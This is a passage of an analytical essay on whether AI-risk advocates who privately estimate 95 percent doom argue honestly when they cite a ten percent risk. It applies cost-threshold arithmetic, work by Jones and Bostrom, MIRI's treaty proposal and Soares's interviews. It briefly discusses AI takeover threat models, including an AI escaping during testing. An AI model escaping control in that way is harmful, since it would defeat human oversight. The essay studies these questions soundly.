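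A direct question makes paltering worse. Participants who imagined paltering after a buyer had asked about the engine rated their own conduct at 2.7, compared with 3.4 when the buyer had not asked. So Ruth has more latitude in a speech than when an interviewer asks for her own estimate.

The researchers also surveyed 184 executives, of whom 52 percent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations. This is their least secure result. Harvard has since found that a co-author, Francesca Gino, committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data, three of the other four authors say she helped collect data only for this survey, and the fourth does not know. The experiments are therefore probably sound.

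Rogers and colleagues expected paltering to be common in politics, but all their experiments were about bargaining, which differs from campaigning on AI. A car seller who palters hides a fault that would lower the price. Ruth hides her own opinion, and a listener who learned it might become more worried about AI or might dismiss her as an extremist. Either way, she has withheld something the listener would use to decide how far to trust her.

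### The case for arguing from someone else's number

In the seventeenth century, John Locke described pressing a person with the consequences of their own principles or concessions, as a lawyer does when arguing from the defendant's own account of an accident. He called this an argument *ad hominem*, a term that did not yet mean a personal attack. Locke also recognized that showing an opponent to be wrong does not show that you are right. If Ruth convinces someone that their own ten percent estimate justifies a halt, she has given them no reason to believe her own estimate of 95 percent.

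*The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls 1997) describes a political version called "reasoning from conjecture". A citizen argues from what they take to be other people's religious or moral beliefs, to show those people that they can accept a shared political principle. Rawls thought this legitimate only if the citizen is open about doing it and says that the premises are not their own. The legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman has since defended the practice against the objection that it is insincere.

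Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024) offer a more exact test in *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*. Someone who argues in the ordinary way presents themselves as believing the premises, the conclusion, and that the premises support the conclusion. If they don't believe all three, they are arguing insincerely. In one example, Sara persuades Michael of a claim while concealing a stronger argument that has convinced her the claim is false. She is insincere even though she believes all the premises she gives him.

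By this test, Ruth argues sincerely when she says "even if you think it is only ten percent", because she believes that a ten percent risk would be too high to accept and that governments should act. But if she uses the survey to persuade someone that the risk is about ten percent, she is in Sara's position, because she does not believe the conclusion. Dalla Rosa and Mancini also describe a mathematician who shows a colleague a proof while admitting that she is not sure it works. They do not count this as insincere, because she has been open about what she believes. Ruth can be just as open by mentioning her own estimate.

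The best reason to argue from ten percent is that a case for action is stronger if it holds across a wide range of estimates. If Ruth rests her case on 95 percent, a sceptic can defeat it by finding one serious flaw in her theory of how AI leads to extinction. The same flaw might lower her own estimate to 30 percent, but a case that needs only a ten percent risk would still stand. Arguing from ten percent also moves the discussion on to whether a halt would work and what its downsides would be.

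### Soares's objection

Some of the sharpest criticism of this way of arguing comes from an advocate who thinks AI doom is likely. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urges people who worry about AI to say what they actually believe. In the discussion below the essay, he lists sentences he considers courageous and others he does not.

Soares's good examples include telling someone, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." Another is an AI developer admitting that all AI companies should ideally shut down, but that they are building superintelligence anyway because they believe they will do it better than the next person. Soares thought this statement was courageous if true of the speaker, though he found the conduct perhaps a bit cowardly.

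One of Soares's bad examples begins, "Even if you think the chance of it happening is very small", and goes on to say that the huge consequences make the problem worth attention. He considered this wrong when the speaker believes the danger is substantial. He also objected when such a speaker talks of "unlikely but extreme cases", or when someone whose real worry is superintelligence talks about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons. His test is whether the speaker has named the central problem and conveyed how dire they think it is.

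Soares was just as critical of vague wording. When another commenter defended talk of measures that "might help mitigate extreme risks", he replied that such wording lets a speaker "pretend the risks are tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday". This is very close to the motte-and-bailey charge, and a speaker can shift between claims this way without giving a number.

Soares's objection does not apply neatly to ten percent. Few people would call a one in ten chance of extinction very small, and Soares argues from 5 percent on his book's website. The phrase "even if you think it is only ten percent" passes his test if the speaker has also explained how bad they think things are, but not if it is all they tell the audience about the danger.

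Soares wrote that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance is really small, and the replies were mixed. One commenter recalled that Quintin Pope, a well-known sceptic, had put it at around 1 percent, and another had met educated sceptics who put it at 1 percent or less. Soares answered that he had allowed for exceptions. The phrase "even if you think the chance is very small" accurately describes the view of a listener like Pope.

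Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed that people should state their concerns plainly but thought they shouldn't treat a contested belief as obvious. A listener who doesn't find it obvious may feel insulted or unable to ask why the speaker believes it. Soares accepted that speakers should consider their listeners' beliefs, and said he was not asking anyone to pretend.

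They disagreed more about why worried people sound unsure. Soares suspected that advocates get absorbed in whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent and convey only that uncertainty when an elected official asks how bad things look, even though they are confident that the race to build superintelligence is reckless. Shlegeris doubted that this happens much. Another participant, who put the risk at around 25 percent, explained that they sound uncertain because they are. They could see many ways for a campaign to stop AI to make matters worse, and could not honestly call for a stop without saying what kind. A listener cannot easily tell this person's sincere hedging from the tactical hedging of someone who puts the risk at 95 percent.

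Soares also believes that blunt speech persuades people better, but his complaint about honesty would stand even if it did not.

### Sentences that disclose the speaker's view

One commenter noticed that the sentences Soares approved of are mostly in the first person, while the ones he rejected tell listeners what they think or ought to accept. This suggests that Ruth can keep the ten percent argument if she adds a few words about her own view.

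| What Ruth might say | A version that discloses her view |
|---|---|
| "Even if you think it is only ten percent, that is too high." | "I think it is about 95 percent. You don't have to agree, because ten percent would already be too high." |
| "Surveyed researchers say about ten percent." | "In a 2023 survey, more than a third of AI researchers gave at least a ten percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. I think it is much more likely than that." |
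| "There is at least a ten percent chance." | "I think the chance is about 95 percent, and I would want to stop even if it were ten." |
| "Taking everyone's view into account, it is ten percent." | "My own estimate is 95 percent. When I allow for the people who disagree with me, I come down to about 20." (Only if she really does.) |
| "I think it is ten percent." | "I think it is 95 percent." |

Soares gives a similar model in a footnote to his essay. The speaker begins "you don't have to agree with me, Mr. Senator", gives their best understanding of the evidence, and offers to work with the senator where their interests overlap. In the same discussion, a commenter mentioned "the usual" claim that the risk is at least ten percent or so, and put their own estimate at much more than 50 percent.

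Ruth doesn't always have to give a number. If she says "I think it is far higher," listeners won't mistake ten percent for her own estimate, and anyone who wants the exact figure can ask.

A joint statement is different, because its signatories may hold estimates anywhere from 10 to 99 percent. "At least ten percent" may be the strongest claim they all accept, and readers know that a group had to agree on the wording. If a reporter then asks Ruth, one of the signatories, for her own estimate, she should say 95 percent.

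## Whether the demands follow from a ten percent risk

An advocate can be open about a 95 percent estimate and still demand something that a ten percent risk would not justify. The ten percent argument then hides the advocate's reliance on a claim they have not defended. Whether this happens depends on the demand, because "strong action" can mean anything from a reporting rule to a threat of war.

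### The threshold for three demands

Suppose that a measure costs a fraction C of everything a catastrophe would destroy, and cuts the probability of catastrophe, p, by a fraction r. On average it saves p × r of what is at stake, so it is worth its cost when

p × r > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ r

The threshold probability is therefore C ÷ r. The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

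| Demand | Cost (C) | Cut in risk (r) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety reporting by AI companies | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 1% |
| A moratorium of some years on more powerful AI | 0.03 | 0.5 | 6% |
| A worldwide ban enforced by military threat | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40% |

The harm from the ban is high because it includes the chance of a war and the loss of AI's benefits for a long time. With these inputs, someone who puts the risk at ten percent should support the reporting rule and the moratorium but not the ban, while someone who puts it at 95 percent should support all three.

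Modest changes to the inputs can reverse the verdicts. If the moratorium cuts the risk by a quarter instead of a half, its threshold rises to 12 percent, and doubling the sacrifice it requires has the same effect. If the ban sacrifices only 4 percent of what is at stake, its threshold drops to 8 percent. The formula also sets the threshold a little too high for measures that require large sacrifices, because it counts the full sacrifice even if the catastrophe happens anyway and leaves nothing to lose. Correcting this lowers the ban's threshold from 40 to 33 percent.

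Even a measure that eliminated the risk would not be worthwhile at ten percent if it required giving up more than a tenth of what is at stake.

Some campaigners for a pause think even a 5 percent risk is enough to justify stopping a company from building something dangerous. They also count harms short of extinction, such as mass unemployment and AI-assisted dictatorship. If preventing those harms is worth 1 percent of what is at stake, the threshold for a moratorium falls from 6 percent to 4. Part of this disagreement is about values. The loss of developers' freedom matters a great deal to people who think developers may build what they like until someone proves it harmful, but hardly at all to people who think developers should first prove their product safe.

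### How the higher estimate can return unnoticed

The formula compares a measure with doing nothing, but governments have other options. Suppose the risk is ten percent and a cheap programme of safety research and testing would remove 40 percent of it. That leaves a risk of 6 percent, which is the moratorium's threshold, so adding a moratorium would barely be worthwhile.

Ruth, the campaigner who puts the risk at 95 percent, sees the same choice differently. She thinks superintelligence is close to uncontrollable, so she expects the cheap programme to lower the risk by perhaps 2 percentage points, to 93 percent. That makes the moratorium an easy decision for her. Her high estimate of the risk and her low opinion of every remedy except stopping come from the same theory.

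The ten percent argument therefore depends on more than the size of the risk. If Ruth tells a moderate estimator that ten percent is enough, but assumes without saying so that safety research is useless, she is still relying on her own theory while arguing from their number. The moderate estimator may well put the risk at ten percent because they expect safety research to work. To argue fairly from their estimate, Ruth has to use their view of the alternatives too, or openly dispute it.

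### Growth against extinction

Economists have tried to work out how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for AI's benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones modelled a planner who decides whether to adopt AI, aiming to maximise people's total expected welfare. In the model, AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone when society adopts it.

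Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, in line with American estimates of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption. He assumes that one person in a hundred dies each year. The result depends heavily on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. When it is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and well-off people are already fairly close to it.

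The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The 4.9 percent comes from Jones's formula, which, with γ at 2, gives a total welfare of 325 units without AI and about 341.7 with AI if humanity survives. The gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, which means a risk below 4.9 percent. Much faster growth adds so little because people are already near the maximum welfare the formula allows. Even immediate infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only to 7.1 percent.

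Longer lives do not lose value in the same way. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, welfare with AI rises to about 458 units and the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent.

These results fit the threshold formula. With γ at 2, giving up AI permanently means losing 4.9 percent of what is at stake. A permanent ban would therefore have a threshold of 4.9 percent if it removed the whole risk, and nearly ten percent if it removed half. But if AI would double lifespans, the loss would be 29 percent, and a permanent ban would not be justified by a ten percent risk, even if it removed all of that risk. Whether a ten percent risk is "too high to accept" thus depends largely on what AI would do for medicine, which the aeroplane comparison leaves out.

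Jones points out that the model omits spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. The model also treats a ten percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of ten percent of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and if they are right, the acceptable risks are lower. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include growth without AI and the safety gained by pausing. An August 2025 correction to the calculations showed that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

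The case for spending money on safety depends much less on the odds. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year.

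Jones's main example assumes a 1 percent extinction risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a year's national income would remove a quarter. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of income. In a third of them it was zero, typically because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

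An advocate who wants a large public safety programme therefore doesn't need the risk to be as high as ten percent, let alone ninety. The same result counts against an advocate who argues from ten percent but dismisses safety research, because at that risk even a moderately effective programme would be an excellent investment.

Governments do not act as if they accept this reasoning. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compared Jones's figures with American spending on asteroid defence. By a rough calculation, that spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method suggests. Chevalier offers two explanations: people may mind extinction less than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may be bad at judging small probabilities. If the second explanation is right, the low spending is a failure to act, and we cannot infer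 from it how much governments should spend.

### The risk of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom names Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed ban, then responds to people who say that even a one in ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease who refuses surgery will die of the disease, whereas someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is in no danger. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

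Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give an average of about 1,400 more years. Launching superintelligence at a risk x of killing everyone then lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

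This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent, still far above ten. Below these limits the average life gets longer, but that does not show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, since most people would refuse a bet with a 97 percent chance of killing them, however many years they could gain.

The choice between launching now and never launching also leaves out waiting, which allows time to make AI safer. Bostrom therefore calculates how long it is best to wait. The figures below are from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, except the ten percent row, which follows from the formula in its appendix.

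| Risk if launched today | Best delay if the risk falls by 10% a year | Best delay if the risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 10% | None | 1.6 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

On Bostrom's assumptions, if safety improves slowly, a person who puts the risk at ten percent should not wait at all, while a person who puts it at 95 percent should wait more than fifteen years. This is the best evidence that an advocate's demands can depend on the higher estimate without the advocate saying so. An advocate who cites a ten percent risk but demands a fifteen-year halt would, on those assumptions, be relying on the 95 percent estimate.

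Those assumptions overstate how many people would die during a short delay, though. If people have an average of 40 years left and the same risk of death every year, 2.5 percent of them die annually. A year of waiting at a ten percent risk lowers that risk by only about one percentage point, so more people would die during the wait than it would save. But the actual death rate is about 170,000 people a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. It is lower because most people alive today will die decades from now. At the actual rate, a year's wait would prevent slightly more deaths than it allowed, so a short pause could be worthwhile at a ten percent risk even with slow progress.

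Other changes also favour waiting. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls slowly rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If the risk is 50 percent and there is no progress on safety, then with the same discounting it is best never to launch.

Bostrom favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then being ready to pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Researchers would learn most about safety during the pause, because they could test the actual system. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

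This caution has not reassured critics. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly an argument for speed, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter predicted that people would quote it in a "motte-and-bailey way", moving between a narrow calculation about life expectancy and a vague sense that faster is better. The author replied that he would not call the paper's focus on existing people the correct one overall. The commenter's complaint is similar to the one against high-doom advocates, and both can be remedied by saying which conclusion the calculation supports.

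### When future generations count

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born. Counting them usually lowers the risk of extinction needed to justify a measure, but how much lower depends on who bears its burdens.

If the ban in the first table deprives people now alive of 20 percent of what they stand to lose, the threshold is 40 percent. Counting nine future generations of the same size, none of whom the ban harms, reduces the loss to 2 percent of the enlarged total and the threshold to 4 percent. But if the ban is permanent and deprives every later generation of the same benefits, the loss stays at 20 percent and the threshold at 40. A larger future also doesn't make a risk of extinction through war any more acceptable, since such a war would destroy that future too. Counting future generations therefore strengthens the case for a temporary halt much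 more than for a permanent one.

Jones found a similar split. If AI delivers infinite consumption and γ is 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent, because future people would also live longer.

Campaigners have a political reason not to rely too heavily on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that arguments from the long-term future can require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which no democratic government could adopt as policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. If a campaigner counts enough future people, almost any chance of extinction will justify a halt, so the case no longer depends on the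 risk being as high as ten percent.

### Why ten percent is not Pascal's mugging

That kind of argument resembles a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises, in return, to use magical powers to save an astronomical number of lives. You are almost sure the stranger is lying, but if the number of lives is large enough, even a tiny chance that the promise is true seems to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Most people conclude that the reasoning is flawed.

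Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and in a 2013 essay he rejected any argument that justifies working on existential risk by multiplying a tiny probability by a huge stake. He thought anyone relying on such a small chance should look for a likelier way to affect the future. He has always based his own case on AI catastrophe being probable.

The ten percent argument avoids the puzzle for the simpler reason that ten percent is not a tiny probability. Some thinkers have proposed ignoring probabilities below a certain level, and the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, suggested about one in 100,000. Ten percent is ten thousand times higher. The argument doesn't need astronomical stakes either, since Jones's spending calculations count only people already alive.

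A single campaign can still have only a small chance of preventing a catastrophe. If it has one chance in a thousand of bringing about a treaty that would halve a ten percent risk, its chance of preventing a catastrophe is one in 20,000. A donor who ignores very small probabilities might hesitate to fund the campaign, but a government deciding whether to sign the treaty faces the full ten percent risk.

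### Whether the ten percent has been earned

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic but deny that the risk is ten percent. The usual reply is that nobody can be sure enough to rule it out. David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises arguments of this type, calls this reply the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025).

Thorstad criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading priority, and in particular a hypothesis called the time of perils. It holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low for an immensely long time. Thorstad considers the hypothesis implausible from the start and poorly supported. He complains that its defenders, instead of supplying evidence, reply that even a 1 percent chance that it is true would make the stakes enormous.

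Thorstad objects that anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities. He imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas songs. Nobody thinks this deserves a 1 percent probability just because it would be terrible. Most strong claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities, because they contradict each other. Small probabilities also weaken an argument that depends on several claims. If it needs three independent claims and each has a 1 percent chance, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

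Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works and had used the 1 percent only as an illustration. Thorstad had earlier called the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive", as if that were enough to set the hypothesis aside, but a hypothesis can be unproven, or even probably false, and still be likely enough to affect a decision. Chappell added that he finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols, and agreed that anyone who doesn't should argue about that directly.

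Chappell is right that a sceptic needs to show that a dangerous possibility is very unlikely, and that calling it "unproven" does not show this. Thorstad is right that the probability needs some basis. Their exchange was not about the ten percent argument, but both points apply to it. An advocate who makes the argument well gives reasons for thinking that the risk is at least ten percent, rather than saying "surely you can't rule out ten percent" and leaving the sceptic to supply the premise.

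The essay *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, from the blog From the New World, takes the sceptical side further by denying that unprecedented disasters deserve even a 1 percent chance by default. It argues that the probability of getting 20 heads in 20 coin tosses is below one in a million, and that many large systems have outcomes similarly close to impossible or certain. But the coin example works because everyone knows the odds of each toss and that the tosses are independent, and nobody knows the equivalent facts about AI. One reader replied that their own low estimate came from adding up several specific ways AI could cause a disaster, which is the sort of support Thorstad asks for.

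The ten percent estimate has more support than the time of carols does. Moderate estimators such as Hinton and Bengio have studied the subject and reached figures in that range, and many of the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least ten percent. These estimates are evidence that informed people find the danger credible, but they cannot replace an argument about how AI would cause a catastrophe, particularly for a listener who doubts that AI researchers can forecast such things.

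### Which treaty demands survive

Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They propose a treaty with no end date, although they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their colleagues at MIRI, sets out a similar plan in detail. Soares commented on a draft but is not an author. The paper says that "even a 10% chance of human extinction" should be enough to motivate worldwide enforcement, so it is fair to test its demands at that figure.

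**Tracking chips.** The treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Monitoring them would reveal some commercial secrets, but people could go on using existing AI. It would also make a later halt easier to enforce, because unregistered chips become harder to find as they spread. A ten percent risk easily justifies this demand, and a much smaller risk probably would too.

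**Halting larger training runs.** The treaty would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². This is a strict limit, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations. If the risk of doom is ten percent, a halt that sacrifices 3 percent of what is at stake is worthwhile if it removes at least 30 percent of that risk. A halt that the United States and China both enforced might do so, but one that pushed the work into secret military projects might not. It could even raise the risk, in which case no estimate of p(doom) would justify it.

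Restricting research follows fairly naturally from the halt, though it looks like the most extreme demand. The treaty proposal cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. After five years at that rate, a developer would need only 1/243 as much, and a limit on computing power would have lost most of its effect. Someone who supports a halt of several years at a ten percent risk therefore has a reason to accept some limits on research. But inspectors would have to keep track of thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, and the proposal acknowledges that governments could abuse such powers.

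**Stopping for decades.** The authors say that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They want an agreement that could last for decades, and that world leaders could end sooner if they judged it safe. If the risk is ten percent, a halt of a few years with an option to renew is much easier to defend than a commitment to decades. The longer the halt lasts, the more people die whom better medicine might have saved, and the more the case for it depends on alignment being extremely difficult.

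**Using force.** Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Whether a ten percent risk of doom justifies threatening force depends mainly on how likely the threat is to end in war. Suppose that a nuclear war would destroy half of what is at stake. If the threat adds a 1 percent chance of such a war to the moratorium's other costs, the risk of doom needed to justify the moratorium rises from 6 percent to only 7. If it adds a 20 percent chance, the threshold is 26 percent, and an advocate who cites a ten percent risk needs a higher figure.

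The treaty proposal also rejects milder plans, such as licensing AI developers, building better defences or using AI to automate safety research. It calls preventing superintelligence until people can build it safely "the only acceptable solution", on the grounds that alignment is too difficult and the research too immature for anything else. These reasons are stated openly, so no premise is hidden. But a reader who has agreed only that the risk is ten percent has not agreed that the milder plans would fail.

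## Whether advocates retreat when challenged and return afterwards

Someone who demands measures that a ten percent risk can't justify has argued badly, but this is a motte-and-bailey only if they also drop the strong claim when questioned and later return to it as though they had answered the question. Dated statements can show whether that happened.

### How to check a record

A record supports the charge if it meets all of these conditions:

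1. The same speaker makes both claims, or an organisation makes both in its own name.
2. Both claims concern the same thesis, meaning the same event, period and conditions.
3. The speaker uses the strong claim to support a demand.
4. Somebody challenges the strong claim, and the speaker offers the weaker one instead of answering.
5. The speaker later resumes the strong claim without any new argument for it.

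Suppose Ruth, the campaigner who puts the risk at 95 percent, says on Monday that AI will almost certainly kill everyone and that safety research is therefore a waste of money. A researcher objects that the methods for controlling AI are improving. Ruth replies that the researcher can't rule out a ten percent risk. On Thursday she tells a parliamentary committee that safety research is a waste of money. The motte-and-bailey charge is fair here, because she repeated her claim without answering the objection. If she had told the committee why today's methods would fail on smarter systems, its members could have judged her argument.

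The question just before the weaker claim is usually the best evidence in a transcript of whether the speaker retreated. If nobody had challenged the speaker, they chose a modest argument and did not retreat to it. A speaker who says "even if you are right about the odds" and keeps defending their own estimate has not retreated either.

One clear instance of retreating and returning proves the charge against a speaker, but it is impossible to prove from blameless interviews that someone who has given hundreds has never done it. The best evidence in a speaker's favour is an occasion when an interviewer attacked the strong claim and the speaker didn't fall back on a low figure for the risk, even though that would have been an easy way out.

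### Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), published in *Time* on 29 March, Yudkowsky wrote that the "most likely result" of building a superhumanly smart AI in anything like current circumstances was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". More than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, had just signed an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Business Insider reported that Yudkowsky refused to sign because the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". He wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" ban. The letter's milder demand and famous signatories would have made it a motte that was easy to defend, but he publicly rejected it.

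*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rests its demand for a halt on the same claim. The philosopher William MacAskill, a critic of the book, posted a summary of it in the discussion around *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, having asked an AI model to write it to keep his own biases out. According to the summary, building superhuman AI would be "predictably fatal for humanity", and the authors "therefore" want an immediate global halt. The charge would be strong if they dropped the claim whenever someone disputed it and went on demanding the halt.

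They do soften their claim slightly. "Most likely" could describe a 51 percent chance, while "everyone dies" allows no exceptions. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says the book's title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". It compares the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend lifting a vial of poison, when a brilliant doctor might just save the friend. The same page calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. A critic who makes them admit that doom is not certain therefore gains little, because the advocates' demands make nearly as much sense at 95 percent as at 100.

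Yudkowsky and Soares do not give up their own claim when they argue on the website that even a 5 percent chance would justify a shutdown, so this argument is not a retreat either.

Interviews are a harder test than a website because the host can press the point. Soares gave three long ones around the time of the book's publication. He recorded Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) with Spencer Greenberg before the book went on sale, though it came out in October. Jon Bateman interviewed him for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), published on 25 September. Two months later he spoke to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*.

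| Interviewer | Challenge | Soares's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | Developers control GPT-5 much better than they controlled GPT-3, so they seem on course to solve the problem. | An AI would behave well in training whether it had good goals or odd ones that happened to overlap with them, so its good behaviour is not evidence either way. |
| Bateman | Many researchers are working on technical solutions. What are they missing? | Many of them give figures such as a 25 percent chance that everyone dies, which would already justify a stop. The figures are also too low. |
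| Mounk | How can anyone be so certain about something so speculative? | There are many separate reasons to expect failure, and each would be enough by itself. |
| Mounk | People might notice the danger and intervene in time. | Humanity could still shut AI development down, but this gets harder as chips spread, and past some point it would be too late. |

Soares defended the strong claim against both Greenberg and Mounk. He told Mounk that his argument relies heavily on people having very little ability to control a sufficiently smart AI, and added, "That is the place where I am happy to argue." He probably would not have given Mounk a premise to attack if he had been preparing to retreat.

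The exchange with Bateman is less clear-cut. Bateman said that much of the field accepts a serious risk but few people agree that the problem is currently unsolvable, and he asked why the technical work would fail. Soares replied that nobody would keep a bridge open if it had a 25 percent chance of collapsing. According to the machine-generated transcript, he then said "I think these numbers are low" and promised to explain why. Bateman next asked about AI executives who feel that the race is inevitable, and the conversation moved on to a treaty. Soares said countries should make clear that they would defend themselves against a rogue superintelligence project, by force as a last resort.

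This resembles a motte-and-bailey. Bateman asked about the strong claim, Soares answered with a weaker one, and Soares later supported a measure that may need the strong one. But he said straight away that he thought the risk was higher than 25 percent, so he had not retreated to that figure, and he had spent much of the interview arguing for the strong claim. Bateman's listeners could fairly complain that Soares dodged the question, but he gave Mounk a direct answer to it in November. He said the two main kinds of safety work were trying to understand what happens inside an AI and testing it for dangerous behaviour. He compared them to two teams at a nuclear power plant, one trying to find out what is going on in the reactor and the other measuring whether it has started to explode.

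Speaking with Greenberg, Soares brought up other people's estimates without having been challenged. He said that AI company leaders who give double-digit odds of killing everyone should publicly call for all the companies, including their own, to be shut down. He again added that their estimates were low. This is an *ad hominem* argument in Locke's sense, which holds people to their own beliefs.

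Between the Bateman and Mounk interviews, Soares restated the strong claim on New Zealand radio. In RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025), he called it a good bet that a child born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. He had never withdrawn the claim, so repeating it was not improper.

Soares has also publicly rejected the tactic. He objects to arguments from very small chances, and he warns in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that people notice when the reasons they hear are not the speaker's own. Stating this policy publicly makes a breach easier to recognize and more embarrassing, though it does not prove that he follows it.

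The charge therefore fails against Soares in these interviews, though the Bateman exchange comes closest to supporting it. It also fails against Yudkowsky's *Time* article and the book, where he states the strong claim and bases his demands on it. That verdict would change if, in even one interview, Yudkowsky answered a challenge by falling back on ten percent and then returned to the strong claim.

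#### Collier's complaint about evidence

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the critic Clara Collier also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of retreating, but over evidence instead of probability. She says they include facts when these support their thesis and otherwise "retreat to the realm of pure reason". For example, they argue that AI will have alien goals because developers train modern systems instead of designing them. Yet Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he expected programmers to design AI by hand.

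Her other example is "fast takeoff", the idea that AI will go quickly from below human ability to far above it. Collier thinks the authors need this premise to show that humanity will get only one chance to make superintelligence safe, but she says they barely mention and never defend it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff.

If his conclusions do depend on that premise, he has disowned it under challenge while keeping them, which would be a motte-and-bailey even though no probabilities are involved. Soares's explanation to Bateman suggests that they may not depend on it. He distinguished between testing an AI that could not escape if the test failed and testing one that could. However slowly AI improves, there has to be a first test of an AI that could escape. Collier would answer that slow progress lets researchers learn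 what to expect from systems almost as capable. She and the authors openly disagree about what the argument needs, so her complaint that the book leaves an important premise undefended is stronger than any charge of evasion.

### The figures in MIRI's own documents

MIRI published *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk, on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. The opening pages give three very different figures. *The Problem* quotes Hinton as saying that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and then that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50 percent. MIRI then says its research leadership would put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

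The motte-and-bailey charge fails against MIRI. An advocate in retreat would give lower risk figures after an objection, but MIRI's figures rise without anyone having objected. MIRI cites Hinton to show that eminent scientists outside the institute are worried, and it bases its own call for action on the belief that extinction is "the default outcome".

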